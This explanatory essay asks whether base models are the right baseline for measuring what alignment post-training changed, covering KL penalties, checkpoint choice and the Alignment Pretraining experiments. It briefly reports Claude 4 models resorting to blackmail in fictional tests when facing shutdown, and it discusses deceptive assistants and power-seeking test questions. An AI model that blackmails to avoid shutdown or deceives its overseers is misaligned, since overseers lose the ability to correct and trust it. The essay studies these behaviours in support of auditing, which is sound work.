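# Should the pretrained model be the reference point for what alignment changed?

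## What is being compared, and the two views of alignment

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these networks in two phases. They first train the network to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. In the second phase, called post-training, they train the base model on example answers and feedback until it behaves as a helpful and safe assistant. Alignment is the part of post-training that shapes the model's behaviour, so that it does what its developers and users intend and declines to do what would cause harm.

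Researchers commonly study what alignment changed by comparing the assistant with its base model. In doing so, they assume that the base model is the right reference point, and usually also that alignment modestly changed what was already there. Both assumptions are easier to judge once the stages of training are clear.

### How a model is made

Pretraining comes first. The developer starts from random parameters, runs text through the network, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives 15.1 trillion tokens as the amount of pretraining text for the largest model.

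A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, completed the same prompt with Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. Both models gave the correct name but differed in what else they wrote.

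Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens for the Allen Institute's open models. The mix emphasises code and mathematics, and deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare for post-training. The K2-Horizon team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage, including records of AI agents carrying out tasks, already in the chat format of the finished assistant. A model can therefore see a lot of assistant behaviour before post-training begins, which matters a good deal for the comparison with the assistant.

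Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the data consists only of requests followed by good responses. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning, it answers Paris. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed, used around 10,000 such examples by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

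In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, so the training needs no ideal answer to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The language model then generates responses, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model. Unlike imitation, both methods act on whole responses and supply examples of what to avoid.

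Reinforcement learning can also use rewards from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers as alternating between these techniques and testing until the model meets its specification, so the stages do not always follow a fixed order. Ettinger and colleagues used the standard order of imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and did the supervised fine-tuning last.

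Some recipes use only a little post-training, while others use a lot. Building the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days, and post-training it took about 9. DeepSeek's R1, which popularized reinforcement learning on checkable problems, used 147,000 GPU-hours for post-training, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. But the final imitation stage of the largest K2-Horizon model ran to 330 billion tokens, more than three times as many as all of Olmo 3's mid-training.

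### A distribution over text, and a policy

The probability a language model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token. So a language model is a probability distribution over all possible texts or, given a prompt, over all possible responses.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the complete response is the action. The probabilities are the same whether we call the model a policy or a generative model, but the standard of success is different. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a generative model ought to capture a varied range of texts, whereas a policy ought to pick the best action. If a language model is rewarded only for a high score,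 the ideal solution puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers commonly guard against this by adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses $y$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

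For each response, take the logarithm of how much more probable it is under $P$ than under $Q$, then average those logarithms, weighting each response by its probability under $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three kinds of response can follow the question about France:

| Response | Base model ($Q$) | Aligned model ($P$) | Contribution in nats |
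|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Paris" | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.354 |
| Lists more questions | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.132 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.187 |

The divergence is about 1.19 nats. Since $e^{1.19}$ is roughly 3.3, a typical response from the aligned model is about 3.3 times as probable under that model as under the base model. Swapping the two models gives 1.62 nats, so the direction of the comparison has to be stated. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it rises steeply when the aligned model often produces something the base model almost never does. A response whose probability rises from one in a million to one in two contributes 6.6 nats by itself.

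### Small edit or new policy

On the small-edit view, alignment only reweights responses the base model could already produce, making the good ones common and the bad ones rare. An early, plain statement of this view appears in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which says that after fine-tuning, the model still captures the distribution of human language, only "slightly skewed". A fine-tuned model in effect predicts which words are most likely to come next, among those that users and raters would approve of.

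This idea is still current among people who train models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because training can only reinforce an attempt that the model sometimes makes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports results consistent with the view that post-training selects or sharpens skills latent in the pretrained model. Lambert calls this the elicitation theory, meaning that training brings out an ability the base model already had. One of his examples is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. The gain shows that the first version left a lot of ability unused, but some of the 13 points may have come from new abilities, since post-training data can teach as well as elicit.

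In its strictest form, the small-edit view treats alignment as conditioning in the sense of probability theory. The aligned model is the base model's distribution narrowed to the cases that fit some piece of evidence, much as a well-chosen prompt would narrow it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) named this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". People sometimes mistake a related mathematical result for the hypothesis. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) states that RLHF amounts to conditioning in the limit where optimisation reaches its ideal solution, but that it is an empirical question whether the models developers actually train are best seen as conditional models.

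The small-edit view can't be false if it means only that the assistant is a reweighting of the base model. A language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so any other model over the same tokens, even one that outputs only chess moves, is a reweighting of it. The view is informative only if it means that the reweighting is simple and mostly moderate. That version would be wrong if the assistant routinely produced responses that no reasonable prompt could get from the base model, or if its behavior in situations the post-training data didn't cover were unrelated to the base model's tendencies.

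On the new-policy view, post-training produces a rule of behaviour that the base model does not explain. The assistant inherits grammar and facts from pretraining, but on this view the rewards and examples of post-training explain which response it chooses and what it pursues over a long task. The view would be wrong if a suitable prompt made the base model behave as the assistant does, including in situations that post-training never covered.

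Reinforcement learning can build a policy from scratch. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that networks with random starting parameters reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. The analogy to language models is limited, because a pretrained model already has many capabilities, and reusing them may be easier than building new ones. Still, these examples suggest that the amount of reinforcement learning matters. Lambert, who sets out the elicitation theory, expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes. By 2026, single experiments on scaling up reinforcement learning took 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the upper end is slightly less than the whole run for R1.

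Marks and colleagues hold an intermediate position. They think post-training mostly selects and refines a character the base model could already simulate, but they consider the strict conditioning view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Three questions inside the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions that can have different answers: how much alignment changed the model, whether the result consists of parts that were already present, and whether knowing the base model helps predict the aligned model's behavior in new situations.

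The distance between a base model and its assistant doesn't reliably show whether post-training added new behaviour. Suppose a base model gives a courteous direct answer 1% of the time and the assistant gives it 99% of the time. The divergence is 4.5 nats, far more than in the example about France, even though the base model already produced every response involved. Now suppose that post-training changes a model on only one prompt in ten thousand, where it installs behaviour 20 nats away from anything the base model would do. The divergence averaged over prompts is 0.002 nats, so an auditor who looked only at the average would report that almost nothing had changed.

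The evidence so far is mixed on whether a model's abilities and internal mechanisms were already present after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in the pretraining data, as the elicitation theory would predict, and another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. The answer may well differ between abilities.

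Prediction has to be tested in new situations, because in familiar ones the post-training data largely determines what the model does, leaving little for the base model to explain. Prediction is also the hardest of the three questions to answer from the other two. An assistant could be made entirely of parts the base model already had, combined in a way nobody would predict from the base model. It could also differ greatly from the base model in ordinary conversation and still behave like it everywhere else.

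### What depends on the answer

If the small-edit view is right, auditors should look for things already present in the base model. A deceptive assistant would draw on the same internal representations that the base model uses for deceitful people in its training text, so auditors could use that text to find those representations. They should also expect the assistant to lapse into the base model's habits wherever safety training was sparse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the possibility that developers who hoped RLHF would give them something other than a text predictor could still end up with one, with different safety properties from those they planned for. If the new-policy view is right, auditors learn more from the rewards and the training tasks, and should expect strategies that earned reward in training and that no human author would have written down.

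The case for putting safety work into pretraining also depends on this, and there is some direct evidence. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted as agents and faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so that in other settings the model tended to revert to expectations about AI from pretraining. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team added these documents to an already pretrained model, so the result supports using pretraining-style text but doesn't show when a developer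 should use it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the earlier intervention by varying how the pretraining data discussed AI. All four versions of the model then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations for imitation and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO, with safety examples in both. The versions that had seen favourable discussion of AI remained more aligned than the baselines. In this study, knowing the base model helped to predict the assistant after imitation and DPO, but the post-training did not include reinforcement learning on the scale that frontier developers now use.

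## Choosing the checkpoint to compare against

"Base model" can refer to more than one checkpoint (a copy of the network's parameters that the developer saves during training). Two auditors who compare the same assistant with different checkpoints can reach different conclusions about what alignment changed. Their choice of checkpoint is separate from the developer's choice of a reference model, which is the frozen checkpoint that a KL penalty keeps the model close to during training.

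### The candidates

Six comparisons are possible for someone with full access to the developer's models and data. Each one picks up different parts of the training.

| Comparison checkpoint | What separates it from the aligned model |
|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | Mid-training and all post-training |
| Mid-trained model | All post-training, including the switch to a chat format |
| Mid-trained model with an assistant prompt | All post-training, minus whatever the prompt alone brings out |
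| Model after imitation training | Preference training and reinforcement learning, on safety and everything else |
| Previous release | Every change in data, design and training between the two releases |
| Control run without the safety data | The safety data |

A lot of training can separate the first two checkpoints. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes 30 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training. MAI-Base-1 is the model after both stages, so a comparison with it misses whatever mid-training changed. Including those changes requires the checkpoint from before mid-training, which a developer may not publish.

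A base model may fail to answer a question only because nothing in the prompt indicates that an answer comes next. Formatting the prompt as a conversation between a user and an assistant fixes this, but the result then depends on the wording. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given the chat format of its assistant version. It did better after they slightly changed the labels. A comment under their post reports a larger effect in Pythia 12B, an older open base model. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. With a short introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help. Depending on the prompt, an auditor could conclude that safety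 training had taught the model nearly all of its refusals or none of them.

Comparing with the model after imitation training shows what the later stages added. This understates the effect of alignment, because the imitation data usually contains refusals and other safety examples. The comparison also depends on the standard order of stages. The largest K2-Horizon model went through imitation last, so there was no later stage to measure.

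The previous release is the natural choice for a company deciding whether to upgrade, and comparing against it requires no access to a base model. But the two releases may differ in pretraining data and size as well as in alignment training. The comparison also doesn't show any behaviour that alignment gave to both releases, so it can miss most of what alignment did.

### Why only a control run isolates alignment

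Safety is a small part of post-training. In the recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* describes, about 150,000 of the example conversations (7%) concerned safety, compared with 228,000 for tool use and 311,000 for reasoning problems with checkable answers. In the preference stage, about 10% of the pairs concerned safety. If we compare the resulting assistant with its base model, we measure the effects of learning to write Python and solve logic puzzles as well as learning to be safe.

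Post-training on data other than safety data can also change how safe the model is. A model that learns to follow instructions gets better at following harmful ones. Suppose a base model gives usable help with only 30% of harmful requests, because it often wanders off the subject. It helps with 80% after post-training without safety data, and with 5% after the full post-training. The assistant's rate is only 25 points lower than the base model's because the rest of post-training raised it by 50 points, which offset part of the 75-point drop from the safety data.

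For any measurement $m$, with $A$ the aligned model, $B$ the base model and $C$ the control run, the two effects add up as follows:

$$m(A)-m(B)=\underbrace{\big[m(C)-m(B)\big]}_{\text{rest of post-training}}+\underbrace{\big[m(A)-m(C)\big]}_{\text{safety data}}$$

$A$ and $B$ alone are enough to measure the left side, but not to determine the separate terms on the right, because many combinations of them give the same total. Adding a checkpoint saved after imitation training splits the total change by stage, but each stage still mixes safety data with other data. The control run is the only candidate whose training differs from the aligned model's in the safety data alone.

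The control should replace the safety examples with an equal amount of neutral material, because simply deleting them would leave it with less training data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* used a similar control one stage earlier. It compared small models mid-trained on specialised text, such as code, with control models that continued training on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens, keeping all other details identical.

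The result of even a careful control applies to only one recipe, since the same safety data may do more or less when combined with other data. Two runs can also differ by chance, so a small gap between them means little without repeats. The auditor also has to decide which examples count as safety data. An ordinary answer that politely corrects a user's mistake also teaches the model how an assistant behaves, and if it stays in the control run, its effect counts as part of the rest of post-training. An auditor who uses "alignment" to mean something broader than safety has to remove more data from the control run.

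Outsiders usually can't make a control run for a commercial model, because they lack the data and the starting checkpoint. Some training recipes produce models that come close to a control. Microsoft AI trained three specialists from the same mid-trained model with the same reinforcement learning recipe: one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. Comparing the third specialist with the other two removes some of the general effects of reinforcement learning, such as reasoning before answering. The comparison can't separate safety from helpfulness, and the specialists also practised different tasks. It applies less directly to the released model, because Microsoft combined the specialists by fine-tuning one model on their outputs and then trained that model with a final round of reinforcement learning.

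### What recent base models have already learned

The usual comparison treats the base model as a neutral summary of human writing, from before anyone tried to shape the model's behaviour, which describes older models better than recent ones. Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at the AI company Arcee, estimates that web text made up roughly 85% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Singh (2026) argues in *The Base Model is Dead* that developers now choose pretraining data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of their computing power.

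Microsoft and NVIDIA took opposite approaches to the data they used before reinforcement learning. The pretraining mix for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 was 54.6% code and 14.9% web text, with web pages about science, mathematics and code counted under those subjects instead. Mid-training then raised science and mathematics to 35% and kept code at 55%, which left 10% for everything else. Microsoft added no text generated by language models, and it tried to remove such text from its web data with a detection model and a list of sites to exclude. When reinforcement learning began, the model had not been trained on any AI reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

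MAI-Base-1 is therefore about as clean a starting point as any 2026 model for studying what post-training added. Its training data is still far from an even sample of human writing, and the filter can't have caught everything, since the web pages run up to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a base model that was already trained on many assistant tasks. Its 20 trillion pretraining tokens included synthetic examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning, covering code, science and general subjects. NVIDIA also generated questions and answers modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks. In a test on a related base model, including these questions and answers during 100 billion tokens of training raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. If an auditor used the version without this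 data as the starting point, those 11 points would look like a gain from post-training.

One of the new datasets consists of multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with reasoning written by an assistant model from Alibaba's Qwen family. So the Nemotron base model was trained on an aligned assistant's reasoning about right and wrong before its own alignment training began. Comparing that base model with the assistant trained from it would miss whatever the base model had already learned from those examples.

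The practice of including fine-tuning-style data in pretraining is at least a year and a half old. *Nemotron-H* (2025), which covers an earlier NVIDIA model family, lists synthetic fine-tuning-style data as one of seven categories of pretraining data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes adding reasoning-focused datasets to that category.

Mid-training makes the boundary even harder to draw, as the assistant-style data in the Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon mixes showed. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, the share of data showing an AI agent at work rises from 1.5% to 3.3% over mid-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training mix that is 90% new material, meant to teach "specific, often niche behaviors and skills". Other open models rewrote text and solved tasks to produce it. A developer could put the same example conversation in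 any of the three stages, but an auditor would attribute its effect to alignment in only one of them. Singh proposes dropping the stage names and distinguishing only between learning from supplied text and learning from rewards. That describes the training more accurately, but it doesn't help locate alignment, which uses both.

#### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse many harmful requests without safety training. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests in a chat format to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% on average and their chat versions 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing everything.

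Kissane and colleagues then checked whether base and chat models use the same internal mechanism to refuse. They averaged the activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, for harmful and for harmless instructions, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Adding it to a base model's activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. They conclude that in these two models, chat training strengthened a mechanism that was already there, as the small-edit view predicts.

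The Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot refusals in their training text, since both models came out after ChatGPT. Commenters on the post also noted that the report on Qwen2, the next version, mentions instruction data and text synthesised by Qwen 1.5 in the pretraining mix, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. If a base model learned to refuse from other companies' assistants, alignment training will appear to have changed it little, partly because pretraining had already taught it some of the same behaviour.

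LLaMA 1 is a useful contrast because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were blunt and brief, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Chat training seems to have changed the mechanism more in this model than in the newer ones. But this is only one model, and a weak one that sometimes repeated the request, so its lack of ability could also explain the difference.

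The LLaMA result and Pythia's 13% suggest that refusals don't come only from chatbot text. People also turn down harmful requests in ordinary writing, and one commenter said that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Human text may supply some tendency to refuse, while chatbot text supplies the familiar wording and perhaps a tidier internal mechanism.

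#### Assistants that say OpenAI made them

Chatbot text in the training data may also explain why some models misidentify who made them. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey that asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?", found that about 60% gave a name other than their own at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The survey's author recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it, and attributes this to ChatGPT being the main example of an assistant in the training data. The answers became more varied as other chatbots appeared in that data.

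The survey covers only finished assistants, so it can't show that their base models would have said the same. Many developers also fine-tuned their early assistants on answers written by ChatGPT, which could produce the same mistake even if pretraining didn't contribute. Asking the base model who it is, in an assistant chat format, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The same post-training on four base models

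*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, gives the most direct answer so far to how much differences between base models matter after post-training. It defines the alignment prior as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character, here an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues changed this prior by changing the text about AI in the model's training data.

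The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The ordinary version used this text unchanged. For the filtered version, they removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the total. In one version these documents showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high, and in the other they showed AI systems behaving badly. All four then went through identical post-training.

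The researchers measured alignment with questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on questions drawn from articles about AI safety. The two right-hand columns give results for the assistant under different system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation.

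| Pretraining text | Base model | Assistant, told it is an AI assistant | Assistant, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After both models had the same post-training, and with the fuller system prompt, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. An auditor who compared each assistant with its own base model would find that post-training had improved the second model by 11 points and the first not at all. The first model had little room to improve, so the size of the change is a poor guide to how aligned the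 assistant is or how good the post-training was.

The system prompt also affects the comparison. The base models were told only that they were an artificial intelligence, so the middle column is the closer match. In that column, post-training improved the ordinary model by less than 4 points. The other 7 or so points come from telling the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The study has no control run without the post-training safety data, so even the smaller gain can't be credited to that data. Tice and colleagues also note that the safety data dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content, while the questions are about deception and power-seeking.

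#### The order of the models changed

The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was the worst of the four as a base model but the second best as an assistant, with a lower rate than both the ordinary and the filtered model. So the base models' rates did not reliably predict even the ranking of the assistants. The same thing happened on a second set of questions and under all four system prompts the researchers tried.

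They suggest that a model which is exposed to bad behaviour early in training represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Timing does seem to matter. When they added the same kind of documents only during mid-training, the base model's rate was 67% and the assistant's was 42%, well above the ordinary assistant's 34%. When they added them in a short extra stage at the end, the rates were 74% for the base model and 43% for the assistant.

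The reversal could be due to chance differences between runs, because resources allowed only one training run per condition and the reported errors reflect only changes in the wording of the prompt. The starting gap was also small, at 6 points on the questions in the table and almost nothing on the second set. In addition, the misaligned model's rate dropped sharply early in mid-training for unexplained reasons, although the share of documents about misaligned AI had stayed the same.

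The late additions also show that a comparison's result can depend heavily on whether it starts before or after mid-training. Mid-training one pretraining checkpoint on half a billion tokens of documents was enough to produce either a base model that made misaligned choices 6% of the time or one that made them 67% of the time. An auditor who used the end of pretraining as the reference point would wrongly attribute that difference to post-training.

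#### What the multiple-choice tests can show

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for long tasks or tool use, and that the test measures a tendency, not the ability to carry it out. A model that has learned which answer a well-behaved AI would give can score well but still behave differently when it isn't given options to choose from.

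The training documents also closely resembled the test questions. For each article-based question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents on similar situations for each of the two synthetic sets. To guard against simple memorising, they also tested the models on 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they generated no documents. The good documents lowered the base model's rate on these questions from 40% to 6%, so the effect extended to new situations of the same general kind. But stories about kind AI companions worked much less well than the targeted documents, and post-training removed most of the differences between the models on personality tests.

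A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary base model's 45% could come partly from confusion, and "misaligned almost half the time" is too strong a reading. Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. To limit this, the researchers averaged over eight versions of each prompt, with the options in both orders, and included multiple-choice practice in mid-training. The practice made the scores more reliable, but it also prepared these base models for the test that compares them with the assistants trained from them.

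### A procedure for choosing and reporting the checkpoint

1. **Write down the claim first.** "Safety training reduced deception" and "post-training reduced deception" need different comparisons. Say which examples and rewards count as alignment.
2. **Match the checkpoint to the claim.** For a claim about alignment alone, use a control run from the same starting model, with neutral data in place of the safety data and all other settings unchanged. Repeat both runs if the budget allows. For a claim about post-training as a whole, use the mid-trained model with an assistant prompt. For a claim about what users will notice, use the previous release.
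3. **Without a control run, make the smaller claim.** Call the result the effect of post-training. A second checkpoint, such as the model after imitation, can show at which stage the change happened.
4. **Find out what the checkpoint had already seen.** Look for chatbot text, instruction data, reasoning traces and documents about AI behaviour in both pretraining and mid-training. If the developer hasn't published this, say so, and test whether the checkpoint already refuses harmful requests or claims to be another company's assistant.
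5. **Ask both models the same questions in several ways.** Keep the wording as close as the two formats allow, vary the assistant prompt and the order of any options, and report the spread of results as well as the average.
6. **Report both scores along with the difference.** Give the exact name of the checkpoint, the stages it had been through, the prompts, and the score that random guessing would produce. A fall from 45% to 34% and a steady 9% describe very different assistants, and the steady 9% is the safer result even though the change is zero.

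## What a KL penalty assumes about the reference model

A KL penalty penalizes an assistant during training for diverging from a frozen reference model. Whether the resulting assistant is a small edit of the pretrained model depends on how strong the penalty was, which model served as the reference, and how long that reference was used before being replaced.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

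$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model.

To find the best policy, write the divergence as a sum and collect everything under one logarithm:

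$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

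The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the starting policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

Under this formula, if the reference model makes response A ten times as likely as response B, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) therefore divides the penalty coefficient by the scale of the reward. An auditor who doesn't know how large the rewards were can learn little from a published value of $\beta$.

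### From a mild edit to a near-total replacement

Suppose that for one prompt the reference model assigns three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta=1$, we multiply the probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^3$ to get 0.700, 0.680 and 1.004. Dividing each by their sum, 2.384, gives about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The table also shows results for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

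| | Reference | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (reward 0) | 70% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 0.01% |
| Response B (reward 1) | 25% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0.2% |
| Response C (reward 3) | 5% | 9.4% | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| KL from reference, in nats | 0 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 2.98 |

All three policies come from training with a KL penalty, but the first stays close to the reference model while the last replaces nearly all of its behavior. Response B has the same reward throughout. It gains a little probability under the stronger penalties, then loses almost all of it at $\beta=0.25$ because C's advantage has a much larger effect there.

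A small divergence does guarantee a small change on that prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is $D$ nats, the probability of any set of responses can differ between the two models by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and about 58 points at 0.68 nats. At 2.98 nats it exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The guarantee depends on the divergence the trained model actually reached, which a developer can measure and report, and not on whether the training code included a penalty.

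If A, B and C stand for kinds of response instead of single texts, the figures in the table are minimums. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* splits the divergence into two parts, one for how often the model gives each kind of response and one for how it words the responses within each kind. The penalty weights both parts equally, so a change in house style alone adds to it at the same rate as a change in the model's answers.

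#### Responses the reference model never gives

Because the formula multiplies by the reference probability, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Exact zeros are rare, and theoretical papers such as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assume that every response has some probability. For a response to rise from a probability of one in a million to one half, its reward must exceed the others' by about $13.8\beta$, which is 13.8 points when $\beta$ is 1 but only 0.14 points when $\beta$ is 0.01.

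In practice, sampling does more than the KL penalty to limit reinforcement learning to what its starting model can already produce. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first reasoning models, describes drawing 16 responses to each question. At that rate, a one-in-a-million response would appear, and could earn a reward, in about one of every 62,000 groups. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), recommends excluding the least likely tokens when sampling for training, which makes some responses impossible in that round.

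### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

To make the correspondence exact, they introduce a yes-or-no event with probability $e^{r(y)}$ given the response $y$, taking $\beta$ as 1. The reward can therefore never be positive, but subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so any reward with an upper limit works. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The optimum is then the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Training fits a network to approximate this distribution, which statisticians call variational inference.

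One can also sample from the optimal distribution without training anything, by drawing responses from the reference model and throwing some of them away. In the worked example with $\beta=1$, this means keeping C every time, B 14% of the time and A 5% of the time. The responses that remain follow the optimal distribution. About one draw in eight is kept, or about one in twenty with $\beta=0.25$. The reference model could therefore already produce every response that the optimum can, which is the mathematical basis for viewing fine-tuning as conditioning.

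The edit can still be large under the Bayesian reading. Strong evidence can overturn any nonzero prior, as it does in the last column of the table. The developer also controls the strength of the evidence by setting $\beta$ and the scale of the reward. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood describes how the data arose, whereas a reward model's score of 3 represents a probability only if someone decides to treat it as one.

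Korbak and colleagues think it is useful in practice to distinguish a reward that describes the wrong target from training that fails to reach the target the reward describes. They also note that their account, which is based on Bayes' rule, doesn't explain an Anthropic team's finding that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

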